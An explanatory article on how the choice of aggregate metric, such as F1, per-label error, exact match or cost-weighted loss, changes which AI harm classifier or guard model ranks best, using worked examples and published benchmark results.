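# How the choice of aggregate metric changes conclusions about harm classifiers

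## What harm classifiers output and how their errors are added up

A harm classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or not, often by kind of harm, such as cyber misuse or self-harm. Developers use these models to screen chatbot conversations, where they are usually called guard models or guardrails, and websites use them to screen user posts. Harm classifiers make many errors. They let some harmful texts pass, block some harmless ones, and sometimes label a harmful text with the wrong kind of harm. People comparing two classifiers usually combine all these errors into one score. There are several standard ways to do this, and the choice among them can determine which classifier looks best.

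### Where a classifier sits

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the usual layout for a chatbot. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output guard checks the answer before it reaches the user. Stopping a bad prompt early avoids running the main model. The output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to prompts that seemed harmless. Many products use only one of the two.

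Systems respond to flagged queries in different ways. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests safeguards on high-risk medical questions and uses every guard as an input filter, so a flagged question gets a standard refusal and never reaches the language model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 flag a query on some risky topics, an older, less capable model answers it instead. A user whose harmless question triggers the safeguard therefore still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

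*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, explains that a guard checking a model's answer can wait for the whole answer or follow it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and step in partway through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later check at Anthropic, in which the model gets a short instruction right after responding to assess the conversation. It returns a judgement on whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

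Classifiers are also used where no chatbot is involved. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a written policy and judge text against it. The company's examples are finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site. In such cases, "harm" means whatever the site's policy forbids. OpenAI also chains classifiers together. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it.

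### Verdicts, labels and scores

The simplest output is a single verdict, safe or unsafe. Many classifiers also give a yes or no for each of several labels, where a label is one kind of harm or one policy. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating text in specialised fields, describes several common models. Llama Guard, from Meta, gives the verdict and names the categories that the text violates. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, reports whether the user's request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

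The verdict often follows from the list, so that any label means "unsafe", but a developer can have the guard predict the two separately. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) predicts the verdict as one task and a list drawn from 14 kinds of harm as another, and the list is used to route items and keep audit logs. Two extra rules can then overturn the verdict. If the guard detects that the chatbot refused, the response counts as safe whatever else the guard predicted, and if it detects a known jailbreak strategy (a trick for getting around a model's safety training), the prompt counts as unsafe. Some guards also have a middle grade. *SalamahBench* describes prompts sorted into safe, controversial and unsafe, so someone has to decide whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe before counting errors in a yes-or-no verdict.

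Harm classifiers usually base their labels on scores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classifier that developers can call from their own software, describes an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. In its worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags only violence.

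A classifier flags an item when its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the opposite, so the same model can behave like many different classifiers. The common default for a probability is 0.5, which scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. It may also change when the model is updated. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its classifier and tells developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

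### Three invented classifiers

Suppose we run three classifiers on a test set of 1,000 messages with three labels: cyber misuse, self-harm and hate. Of these messages, 900 are harmless and 100 are harmful, and each harmful message has exactly two of the three labels.

- Classifier A gives one of the two correct labels on all 100 harmful messages, and never both. It also puts one label on each of 20 harmless messages.
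- Classifier B gets both labels right on 70 harmful messages and gives no label at all on the other 30. It puts one label on each of 5 harmless messages.
- Classifier C gets both labels right on 48 harmful messages, gives one correct label on 50 and none on 2. It leaves every harmless message alone.

For now, any label counts as a flag. A miss is a harmful item that the classifier lets pass. A has no misses, B has 30 and C has 2. The miss rate is the share of harmful items missed, and recall is one minus the miss rate, so recall is 100% for A, 70% for B and 98% for C. A has perfect recall even though it never labels a harmful message completely, because one correct label is enough to flag the message.

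A false alarm is a harmless item that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items flagged. Classifier A flags 20 of the 900 harmless messages, a rate of 2.2%. The rate is 0.6% for B and zero for C. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A flags 120 messages, 100 of them harmful, so its precision is 83%. B's precision is 93% and C's is 100%.

Real guards can score similarly on one of these measures and quite differently on another. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B each block more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama-Guard-3-1B also blocks 64 of the harmless clinical questions (6.4%), compared with only 1.3% for ShieldGemma-2B.

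F1, a popular metric, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. A's F1 is 0.91, B's is 0.80 and C's is 0.99. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, uses F1 to evaluate guards and computes it separately for the prompt, the model's written reasoning and the final answer.

Published figures don't always follow these definitions, and one difference is what counts as harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and adds that the company knowingly blocks some benign or borderline uses to keep a wider safety margin. A benign question blocked on purpose is a false alarm as defined here, but not under Anthropic's definition.

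Second, how often a classifier fires is different from how often it is wrong. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct catches and false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that a later rewrite of the classifier's rules cut the number of biology questions diverted to an older model by about 85%. Users had complained loudly about harmless questions being diverted, so most of that drop is probably fewer false alarms. But the 85% figure alone can't confirm this, because diversions would also drop if the classifier missed more harmful questions.

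Recall has a similar problem, because measuring it requires knowing which items are harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that on Fable 5 their self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This recall is measured against another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't count toward the 78% figure.

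Prevalence, written π, is the share of items that are harmful. It is 10% in the example. In the test sets that Artificial Analysis used, it ranges from roughly 7% in ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot, to 44% in XSTest, a hand-built set with 200 unsafe prompts among 450. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on prevalence, as long as the harmful items stay equally hard to spot and the harmless ones equally easy to mistake for harmful ones, but precision depends on it heavily. If classifier A runs on traffic where one message in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 messages it catches all 100 harmful ones and raises about 2,220 false alarms. The same classifier's precision therefore falls from 83% in the example to about 4%.

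### Adding up the labels

None of the figures so far looks at whether the labels are right. Two common scores do.

Per-label error is the share of yes-or-no label decisions that are wrong. With 1,000 messages and three labels, there are 3,000 decisions. A misses one label on each of 100 harmful messages and adds a wrong one to each of 20 harmless messages, which makes 120 errors, or 4.0%. B misses two labels on each of 30 messages and adds 5 wrong ones, which makes 65 errors, or 2.2%. C misses one label on each of 50 messages and two labels on each of 2 messages, which makes 54 errors, or 1.8%. Scores can also be reported separately for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) does this for 13 categories, using a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950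 for sexual content, a spread that an average would hide.

Exact match is the share of items on which every label is right. A gets 880 harmless messages right and no harmful ones, for a score of 88.0%. B gets 895 harmless and 70 harmful messages right (96.5%), and C gets 900 and 48 (94.8%). OpenAI scored gpt-oss-safeguard this way and called the metric multi-policy accuracy. The model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels on all of them.

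(In the wider research on giving one item several labels, per-label error goes by the name of Hamming loss, and exact match is also subset accuracy. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) gives both sets of names.)

B therefore scores better on exact match and C scores better on per-label error, even though both metrics use the same predictions. B makes 65 label errors, but they fall on only 35 messages because each of its misses produces two errors. C makes 54 errors, spread over 52 messages. Exact match counts a message as wrong only once, however many of its labels are wrong, so it favours a classifier whose errors fall on the same messages.

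There is a limit to how far the two scores can drift apart. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, give the relation for any classifier with c labels:

per-label error ≤ 1 − exact match ≤ c × per-label error

The left-hand inequality becomes an equality when every faulty item has all its labels wrong, and the right-hand one does when every faulty item has exactly one wrong label. Classifier A is at the right-hand limit because its exact-match error of 12.0% is three times its per-label error of 4.0%. The gap is modest with three labels but can be much larger with 13 or 14, as in some of the guards above. A per-label error of 2% is compatible with an exact match anywhere from 74% to 98% with 13 labels, and from 72% to 98% with 14.

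### Adding up the costs

Both scores treat a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, whether the score counts errors by label or by message. That is hard to defend for a message asking for help with an attack on a hospital's network. Decision theory instead gives each kind of error a cost and adds up the costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard version, a small table with one cost for each combination of predicted and true class. A cost can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged.

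If correct decisions cost nothing, this leaves a single number to choose, the cost ratio λ: the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. The expected cost is then the average cost per item, in units of one false alarm:

expected cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

If any flag blocks the message and a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the formula gives B a weighted error of 0.9 × 5/900 + 0.1 × 50 × 0.30 = 0.005 + 1.5 = 1.505 per message, or 1,505 for the whole set. Nearly all of it comes from the 30 misses. A has no misses and 20 false alarms, so its total is 20. C's total is 100, from two misses. Wrong labels from A and C on messages they flagged add nothing to these totals, because the system blocks a flagged message whatever its label.

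| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages with both labels right | 0 | 70 | 48 | |
| Harmful messages with one label right | 100 | 0 | 50 | |
| Misses | 0 | 30 | 2 | |
| False alarms | 20 | 5 | 0 | |
| Exact match | 88.0% | 96.5% | 94.8% | B |
| Per-label error | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | C |
| Total cost at λ = 50 | 20 | 1,505 | 100 | A |

Each of the three scores ranks a different classifier first. Exact match ranks them B, C, A, and cost ranks them in the reverse order, A, C, B.

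A useful classifier has to beat two baselines that need no classifier, flagging nothing and flagging everything. Flagging nothing gets every harmless message right, so its exact match is 90.0%, which is better than A's, but its cost is 5,000. Flagging everything has a cost of 900, one for each harmless message blocked, which is less than B's 1,505. So at this cost ratio, exact match ranks A below flagging nothing, although A has the lowest cost of the three classifiers, and it ranks B first, although B has a higher cost than flagging everything.

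The 50 is an invented number, and the ranking of the classifiers depends on it. C's two misses cost 2λ and A's false alarms cost 20, so the two classifiers have the same expected cost at λ = 10. This cost ratio is called their break-even ratio. C is the better choice below it, and A is better above it. B never has the lowest expected cost, because C has fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

The other assumption, that any flag blocks the message, matters just as much. Suppose instead that the labels route each message to specialist teams, one for self-harm and another for cyber misuse. A message about both that gets only one label then reaches only one team. A misses one of the two labels on every harmful message in the set, and its cost of 20 doesn't include any of these errors.

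Artificial Analysis ranks guards by their average F1 but concludes that there is no single best guardrail, because the right one depends on how much a missed harmful message and a blocked harmless one each hurt the product. Buyers would like to compare guards by deployment loss, which is the harm and expense that a classifier's errors cause where it is used, given what the system does with its output. No test set measures this loss directly, so a score has to stand in for it, and the question is which way of adding up the errors comes closest. The competing methods are to score each label separately, to count an item as correct only when every label is right, to score only the flag-or-pass verdict, to assign a weight to each kind of error, or to average the weighted loss over a range of weights.

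## The case for scoring each kind of harm separately

Scoring labels separately means treating a guard with 14 labels as 14 classifiers, each with its own recall, false-alarm rate and F1. The main reason is that some kinds of harm are far more common than others, and a single score mostly reflects the common ones. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes 13,997 prompts collected to train and test Meta's first guard. Of the harmful ones, 3,915 are about planning crimes and only 89 are about suicide or self-harm. A guard that missed all 89 and caught every other harmful prompt would have an overall recall of 98.7%.

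A mental-health service would find that guard useless. Rare harms can be the most serious and also the hardest to spot. An operator who knows which label is weak can lower that label's threshold, add a specialist classifier or send doubtful messages to human reviewers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard trained on finely divided categories, also argues that separate scores show where a guard fails and that operators can map fine labels onto their own rules.

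### Three ways to combine the labels

For each label j, let TPⱼ be the number of items that correctly get the label, FPⱼ the number that get it wrongly, and FNⱼ the number that should have it but don't. In these terms, the F1 for one label is

F1ⱼ = 2TPⱼ / (2TPⱼ + FPⱼ + FNⱼ)

With c labels, there are three common ways to get a single number:

- Micro average (pooled): add up the counts first, then compute one F1. Micro F1 = 2ΣTPⱼ / (2ΣTPⱼ + ΣFPⱼ + ΣFNⱼ)
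- Macro average (equal weight): compute an F1 for each label, then take the plain mean. Macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_c) / c
- Worst label: keep only the lowest score. Worst-label F1 = min(F1₁, F1₂, …, F1_c)

Recall and precision have the same three versions. Suppose we test two classifiers, D and E, on 10,000 messages. Of these, 1,000 contain hate, 50 others concern self-harm, and the rest are harmless.

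| | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| Hate: caught / missed / wrongly labelled | 950 / 50 / 50 | 850 / 150 / 150 |
| Self-harm: caught / missed / wrongly labelled | 10 / 40 / 10 | 45 / 5 / 5 |
| F1 for hate | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| F1 for self-harm | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Micro F1 | **0.93** | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | **0.88** |
| Worst-label F1 | 0.29 | **0.85** |

D scores higher on the micro average because 95% of the positive labels are for hate. E scores higher on the other two because D misses four in five self-harm messages.

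Per-label error also favours D, and it makes both classifiers look excellent. D makes 150 errors in 20,000 decisions (0.75%) and E makes 310 (1.55%). Most labels are absent from most items, so nearly all of these decisions are easy, such as not labelling a recipe as self-harm. A classifier that flags nothing has a per-label error equal to the average number of labels per item divided by c, the number of labels in the list, so its error shrinks as the list grows. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages and three labels, flagging nothing gives an error of 6.7%, but with 14 labels and the same messages, the error would be 1.4%. F1 doesn't have this problem because its formula doesn't count correct decisions to leave a label off.

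### Results by domain

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards in eight domains with *GuardSet-X*, a benchmark also called Poly-Guard. They started from more than 150 real policy documents, such as Instagram's rules and American bar associations' guidance, and used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote items that break each rule. Another prompt produced harmless counterparts on the same topics, so about half of the 100,000 or more items are harmful.

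They ran every guard at its default settings and reported recall, the false-alarm rate and F1. They decided against measures that need a score for each item, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, because several commercial guards don't return scores and there is no clear evidence that the other guards' probabilities are calibrated. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker, because this area depends only on how the scores rank the items, and badly calibrated scores can still rank them well. Using the default settings also shows each guard at only one threshold, so a low recall may just mean that its maker chose a default that flags fewer items.

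The leaders differ by domain:

| Domain | Highest F1 | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Social media (three parts) | LLM Guard, 0.76–0.79 | WildGuard, 85–88% |
| EU AI Act | Granite Guardian 3B, 0.68 | Granite Guardian 3B, 79% |
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | MDJudge 2, 0.82 | WildGuard, 90% |
| Human resources (two parts) | Granite Guardian 5B, 0.82–0.85 | Granite Guardian 3B, 87–89% |
| Finance | Granite Guardian 3B, 0.90 | Granite Guardian 3B, 86% |
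| Law | Granite Guardian 3B, 0.80 | Llama Guard 2, 87% |
| Education | Granite Guardian 3B, 0.80 | Granite Guardian 3B, 84% |
| Code generation | Granite Guardian 5B, 0.64 | Aegis Defensive, 56% |
| Cybersecurity | MDJudge 2, 0.89 | LLM Guard, 90% |

LLM Guard, run here on GPT-4o, has the highest F1 for social media but ranks only sixth for cybersecurity, and it is well behind IBM's Granite Guardian models in human resources and education. A buyer who looked only at an overall average would miss these differences.

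Recall should be reported with the false-alarm rate, though. Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall in law. In the part built from the Texas bar's rules, it caught 37 of the 40 harmful requests, but its F1 of 0.632 implies that it also flagged all 40 harmless ones. F1 should also be compared with a baseline. When half the items are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, and no guard reaches that for code generation.

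The finer categories show larger gaps. On Instagram's rules, Google's ShieldGemma 9B has an F1 of 0.859 for harassment of protected groups and 0.000 for misrepresenting one's identity. Kang and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama Guard on these rules. The macro average rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, mostly because of categories such as misinformation, which rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. For a forum mainly concerned with hate speech, upgrading from the third version to the fourth would have made detection slightly worse, despite the better average.

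A guard that does no better than chance can even get the higher average. Averaged over the eight domains, the small version of Llama Guard 3 (1B) has a higher F1 than the large one (8B), 0.485 to 0.423, and Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger guards aren't always better. However, the small model's F1 is between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain, which is about what random guessing would get on a balanced test. The large model's F1 ranges from 0.14 for code generation to 0.82 for cybersecurity, so it clearly detects some harm in cybersecurity, which the small model apparently doesn't.

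*ExpGuard* covers fewer domains but gives miss rates beside F1. Its test set has 964 items from finance, 771 from medicine and 540 from law, many of them harmful requests phrased in technical jargon. The guard of the same name has the highest F1 in all three domains, for prompts as well as for answers. On prompts, it scores 0.941 in finance, 0.912 in medicine and 0.946 in law, and misses 9.7%, 14.2% and 7.7% of the harmful ones. The gaps are wider on answers:

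| Guard, judging answers | Finance: F1, misses | Medicine: F1, misses | Law: F1, misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 0.967, 4.4% | 0.862, 20.1% | 0.924, 7.1% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.918, 14.2% | 0.780, 41.7% | 0.881, 10.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.876, 20.1% | 0.819, 22.6% | 0.804, 28.8% |
| WildGuard | 0.824, 29.6% | 0.628, 54.3% | 0.831, 27.6% |

ExpGuard misses 10.5% of harmful answers overall, but a hospital should expect it to miss closer to 20%. Second place also varies by domain, going to Aegis-Guard-Defensive in finance and law and to Llama Guard 3 in medicine. ExpGuard has an advantage because the same process produced its training data and the test. Experts checked only the finance labels. The medical and legal labels rest on agreement among three language models, so the medical result, ExpGuard's weakest, is also one of the less certain ones.

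Neither benchmark uses the same kind of average throughout. The 10.5% is a macro average of the three domains, but ExpGuard's overall F1 on answers looks pooled, because at 0.927 it is above the plain mean of 0.918. In *GuardSet-X*, the average F1 is a macro average for Instagram and pooled for the Texas bar. Readers who have the separate figures can work out which kind of average was used.

### Guards with different labels

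Comparing guards label by label is harder when their labels don't match, a problem Inan and colleagues faced in 2023. Llama Guard had six categories of harm, OpenAI's classifier had eleven, and Google's Perspective API scored things like toxicity and insults but had no category for self-harm. Matching the categories by hand would have left gaps, and two companies can define a category differently even when they give it the same name.

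The overall verdict was based on the highest score that a classifier gave to any of its own categories, whether or not that category was the right one. There were two options for testing each label separately. The 1-vs-all test counts both harmless messages and messages with other harms as negatives, while the 1-vs-benign test uses only harmless messages as negatives.

The choice matters a great deal for a classifier that confuses one harm with another. Suppose a classifier labels every harmful message in the example above "self-harm" and gives no harmless message that label. When it is scored against harmless items only, it finds all 50 self-harm messages with no false positives, so its F1 is 1.0. When it is scored against all other items, the 1,000 hate messages count as false positives, which lowers its precision to 4.8% and its F1 to 0.09.

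Inan and colleagues used 1-vs-all for Llama Guard because they could instruct it to look for one category at a time. They used 1-vs-benign for the commercial classifiers when testing them on labels other than their own, because there was no straightforward way to match the classifiers' fixed outputs to the new categories. They warned that 1-vs-benign may remove the hardest negatives and give optimistic results, which would favor the commercial classifiers in this comparison.

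The stricter option can also be unfair. When Inan and colleagues ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set, it lost points for giving the wrong category to messages it had correctly judged unsafe. OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. Llama Guard's categories don't make that distinction, so part of the penalty came from the difference in categories. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the documentation for a later version, still cautions that comparisons are not straightforward, because each guard follows its own policy and should do better on test data that matches that policy.

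Many recent evaluations avoid the problem by ignoring the guard's own labels. *GuardSet-X* and *ExpGuard* sort the test items by category or domain and check only whether the guard flags each item as unsafe. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard that outputs only safe or unsafe, and uses categories only to balance its data and break down its results. It publishes scores for 14 categories and omits a fifteenth, whose test items still count in the aggregates. Ignoring the guard's labels is a return to 1-vs-benign scoring, although the harmless counterparts in *GuardSet-X* make the test harder than it was in 2023. This scoring can show which harms a guard misses, but not which ones it confuses with each other.

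Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, test directly whether a guard model confuses one category of harm with another. Their own guard, also called Shieldstral, answers a yes-or-no question about a text, so an operator can apply any policy by phrasing it as a question. For each category, the test pairs a text that fits the question with a harmful text from a neighbouring category. When the question is whether a text involves deliberate physical harm, for instance, the text that should get a "no" describes a kidnapping. The developers designed the test's 52 narrow categories separately from the ones used in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored an F1 of 0.941 on this test and Shieldstral scored 0.913, although the two had tied at 0.849 on ordinary safety benchmarks for text.

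### Objections and a reply

The most practical objection is that a long list of scores doesn't show which classifier to choose. Scoring 19 guards on 400 categories with three measures produces more than 22,000 numbers. Even a short list may not settle the choice. On Instagram's 23 categories, LLM Guard has a higher F1 than WildGuard in 14 and a lower one in the other 9. LLM Guard also has the highest macro average of all the guards, 0.769, but its lowest category score is 0.473, compared with 0.596 for Granite Guardian 3B. A classifier that flags everything would score about 0.667 in every category, so it would beat all 19 guards on worst-label F1.

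Rare labels also have few test items. In the law part of *GuardSet-X*, recall in many categories moves in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests five harmful items per category. A guard that catches all five could still have a true recall of 55%, since a guard with that recall would catch all five about one time in twenty. The score on the worst label is especially unreliable. If a guard's true recall is 80% in each of 12 categories with five harmful items apiece, then about half the time at least one category will show a recall of 40% or less by chance alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* generates more examples for categories with few items. This increases the number of items but helps with real traffic only if the generated examples resemble it.

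Having few examples of a harm distorts F1 in another way. In Inan and colleagues' results for prompts, GPT-4 has an F1 of 0.741 for criminal planning but 0.075 for self-harm, even though it caught every self-harm prompt. The published figures are consistent with GPT-4 having flagged roughly 620 harmless prompts, all of which the 1-vs-benign test counted against every category. Those false positives give a precision of 0.595 for criminal planning, which had nearly a thousand prompts, but 0.039 for self-harm, which had about 25. So the low self-harm score mostly reflects how few self-harm prompts the test contained.

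Macro averaging gives every label equal weight, which is an assumption about how much each kind of error matters. One missed item of label j lowers macro recall by 1/(c × nⱼ), where c is the number of labels and nⱼ is the number of test items with label j. In the example with D and E, a missed self-harm message counts as much as 20 missed hate messages. If the test set had twice as many self-harm messages, it would count as much as 10. An operator may well think that self-harm deserves 20 times the weight, but the ratio comes from the make-up of the test set, not from a judgement about harm.

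How developers divide up the labels also changes the weights. Calvi and colleagues' training categories include 15 kinds of hate out of 73, and their test categories include 4 out of 52. Hate would make up 21% of a macro average over the first list and 8% over the second. Micro averaging has the opposite bias because it gives every labelled item the same weight, so the most common harm can dominate the score.

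These are good objections to any particular way of combining the labels, but they don't count much against reporting each label's results first. Readers who have the counts for each label can compute a micro average, a macro average or the worst label's score, or apply their own weights, and redo this when priorities change, but they can't recover the counts from an average. The counts also show which scores are based on only five items. It therefore seems best to publish each label's score with its counts and false-alarm rate, and to treat the choice of weights as a separate decision that the operator has to defend.

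Some aggregate metrics can't be computed from the per-harm scores alone. Exact match, for example, also depends on whether a classifier's errors on different labels fall on the same messages, which can differ between two classifiers with identical per-harm scores.

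## The case for counting an item right only if every label is right

The argument for exact match is simplest when one classifier applies several policies. Suppose a gaming forum bans cheating, harassment and posts that encourage self-harm, and a moderator wants to know which rules a post breaks. If the classifier correctly reports harassment but wrongly adds cheating, its answer is wrong, and someone has to catch the error before the forum warns the user.

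OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to label text according to a developer's own policies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) adds a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which a site could use alongside its own rules. As a site adds policies, a good average score per policy becomes a weaker guarantee that any particular post gets every label right.

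### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports multi-policy accuracy, an exact-match metric, on internal data. It reports F1 on ToxicChat and on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | **52.2%** | 82.8% | **81.3%** |
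| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | **82.9%** | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | **82.9%** | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's in-house moderation model, and gpt-5-thinking is a much larger general-purpose model. OpenAI made the two safeguard models by training the two gpt-oss models further.

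The six models' scores span 20 points on multi-policy accuracy, but only 4 points on F1 for the 2022 set and 5 for ToxicChat. The extra training raised the larger gpt-oss model's multi-policy accuracy by almost 14 points, but its F1 by less than 3 points on either dataset. A buyer who looked only at F1 could conclude that the training hardly mattered.

The order of the models changes too. On multi-policy accuracy, gpt-5-thinking is behind both safeguard models, but on ToxicChat, which is scored by F1, it is ahead of both. The change of metric may have had nothing to do with this, because the data and the policies also differ, and OpenAI used a short hand-written prompt for ToxicChat. The order also changes between datasets when the metric stays the same. On the 2022 set, which is also scored by F1, gpt-5-thinking is 3 points behind the safeguard models. Per-policy scores on the internal test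 would help settle whether the metric affected the order, but OpenAI published neither these scores nor the number of policies.

The smaller safeguard model is ahead of gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points, although OpenAI calls the safeguard models' lead especially surprising given their size. If the test had 1,000 items, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 points.

### How a strict count widens small gaps

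Suppose a classifier is right on each policy with probability p, and its errors on different policies are independent. With c policies, it gets every label on an item right with probability p^c. If OpenAI's test had ten policies, the Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would correspond to 93.7% per policy, and gpt-5-thinking's 43.2% to 91.9%. A gap of 1.8 points per policy would become a gap of 9 points in the share of items with every label right.

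| Number of policies | Exact match at 93.7% per policy | Exact match at 91.9% per policy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 91.9% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 65.7% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 52.2% | 43.2% | 9.0 |
| 20 | 27.2% | 18.7% | 8.6 |
| 40 | 7.4% | 3.5% | 3.9 |

The wider gap reflects a real difference for an operator who needs every label on a post to be right. One model would leave about 48 posts in 100 with at least one wrong label, and the other about 57. That difference is hard to see in their per-policy scores of 93.7% and 91.9%.

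But the widening depends on how good the classifiers are. A small difference in p changes exact match by about c × p^(c−1) times as much. With ten policies, this factor is around 5 when p is 93% but below 1 when p is under about 77%. Two weak classifiers with 70% and 75% accuracy per policy would get 2.8% and 5.6% of items completely right, so exact match would make them look more alike than per-policy accuracy does. The table also shows that exact-match scores from tests with different numbers of policies aren't comparable.

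Exact match widens the gap between the two models but gives weaker evidence that one is better, because it reduces ten decisions on each item to one and so loses information. With 1,000 test items and independent errors, the 9-point gap in exact match would be about 4.0 times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation), while the 1.8-point gap in per-label accuracy would be about 4.8 times its own.

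Errors on different policies are probably not independent, since an ambiguous post is likely to cause errors on several at once. Wu and Zhu's inequality gives the possible range of accuracy per policy without assuming independence. With ten policies, the Safety Reasoner's accuracy per policy could be anywhere from 52.2% to 95.2%, and gpt-5-thinking's from 43.2% to 94.3%. Because these ranges overlap, gpt-5-thinking could be the more accurate of the two per policy.

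Exact match is also very sensitive to mistakes in the reference labels. If human reviewers mislabeled 2% of items on each of ten policies, and the errors were independent, a perfect classifier would score only 82%. At 5%, it would score 60%. Some of the failures in OpenAI's test may therefore be disagreements with a doubtful reference label. OpenAI also doesn't report what a classifier that flagged nothing would score on this test.

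### The best answer depends on the metric

Exact match and per-label error can call for different answers to the same message, even from a classifier that knows every probability. Suppose a user asks how to get a gun by tonight. The text alone doesn't settle what the user wants. There is a 40% chance that the request is harmless, a 30% chance that only the label "weapons" applies, and a 30% chance that both "weapons" and "self-harm" apply. The classifier has four possible answers:

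| Answer | Chance that both labels are right | Expected per-label error |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | **40%** | 45% |
| Weapons only | 30% | **35%** |
| Weapons and self-harm | 30% | 55% |
| Self-harm only | 0% | 65% |

The best prediction under exact match is "no harm", although the message has a 60% chance of being harmful. The best prediction under per-label error is "weapons only", because "weapons" has a 60% chance of applying and "self-harm" only 30%.

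Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, worked out the general rules. Expected per-label error is the average of the chances of being wrong on each label, so a classifier can minimise it by choosing the likelier value for each label separately. The expected exact-match error is one minus the probability of the chosen combination, so the classifier should choose the likeliest combination. Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020), in *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers*, give the same rules, which for a text x are:

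- Per-label error: give label j if P(label j applies | x) > 1/2.
- Exact match: give the combination y with the highest P(y | x).

Under the exact-match rule, the best answer can be "no harm" even when a classifier assigns a fairly high probability to a message being harmful. With 14 labels, 16,383 combinations mean that a message is harmful and only one means that it is harmless. When it is unclear which labels apply, the probability of harm is divided among many combinations, and "no harm" can be more probable than any one of them. In the gun example, merging the two labels into one would change the best answer under exact match from "no harm" to "harm".

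Per-label error doesn't reliably avoid this problem, as a construction from a proof by Dembczyński and colleagues shows. Suppose a message has a 45% chance of being hate alone, a 45% chance of being both cyber misuse and self-harm, and a 10% chance of being harmless. Each of the three labels has a probability of 45%, so the per-label rule assigns none of them, and a message that is 90% likely to be harmful is classified as "no harm". Exact match does better here because predicting either harmful combination has a higher expected score than predicting "no harm". Neither metric directly measures whether the classifier can tell that a message is harmful at all.

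The two rules agree when the most likely combination of labels has a probability of at least 50%, because every label value in that combination is then at least 50% likely too. This covers most clear-cut messages, so the choice between the metrics matters mainly for ambiguous ones.

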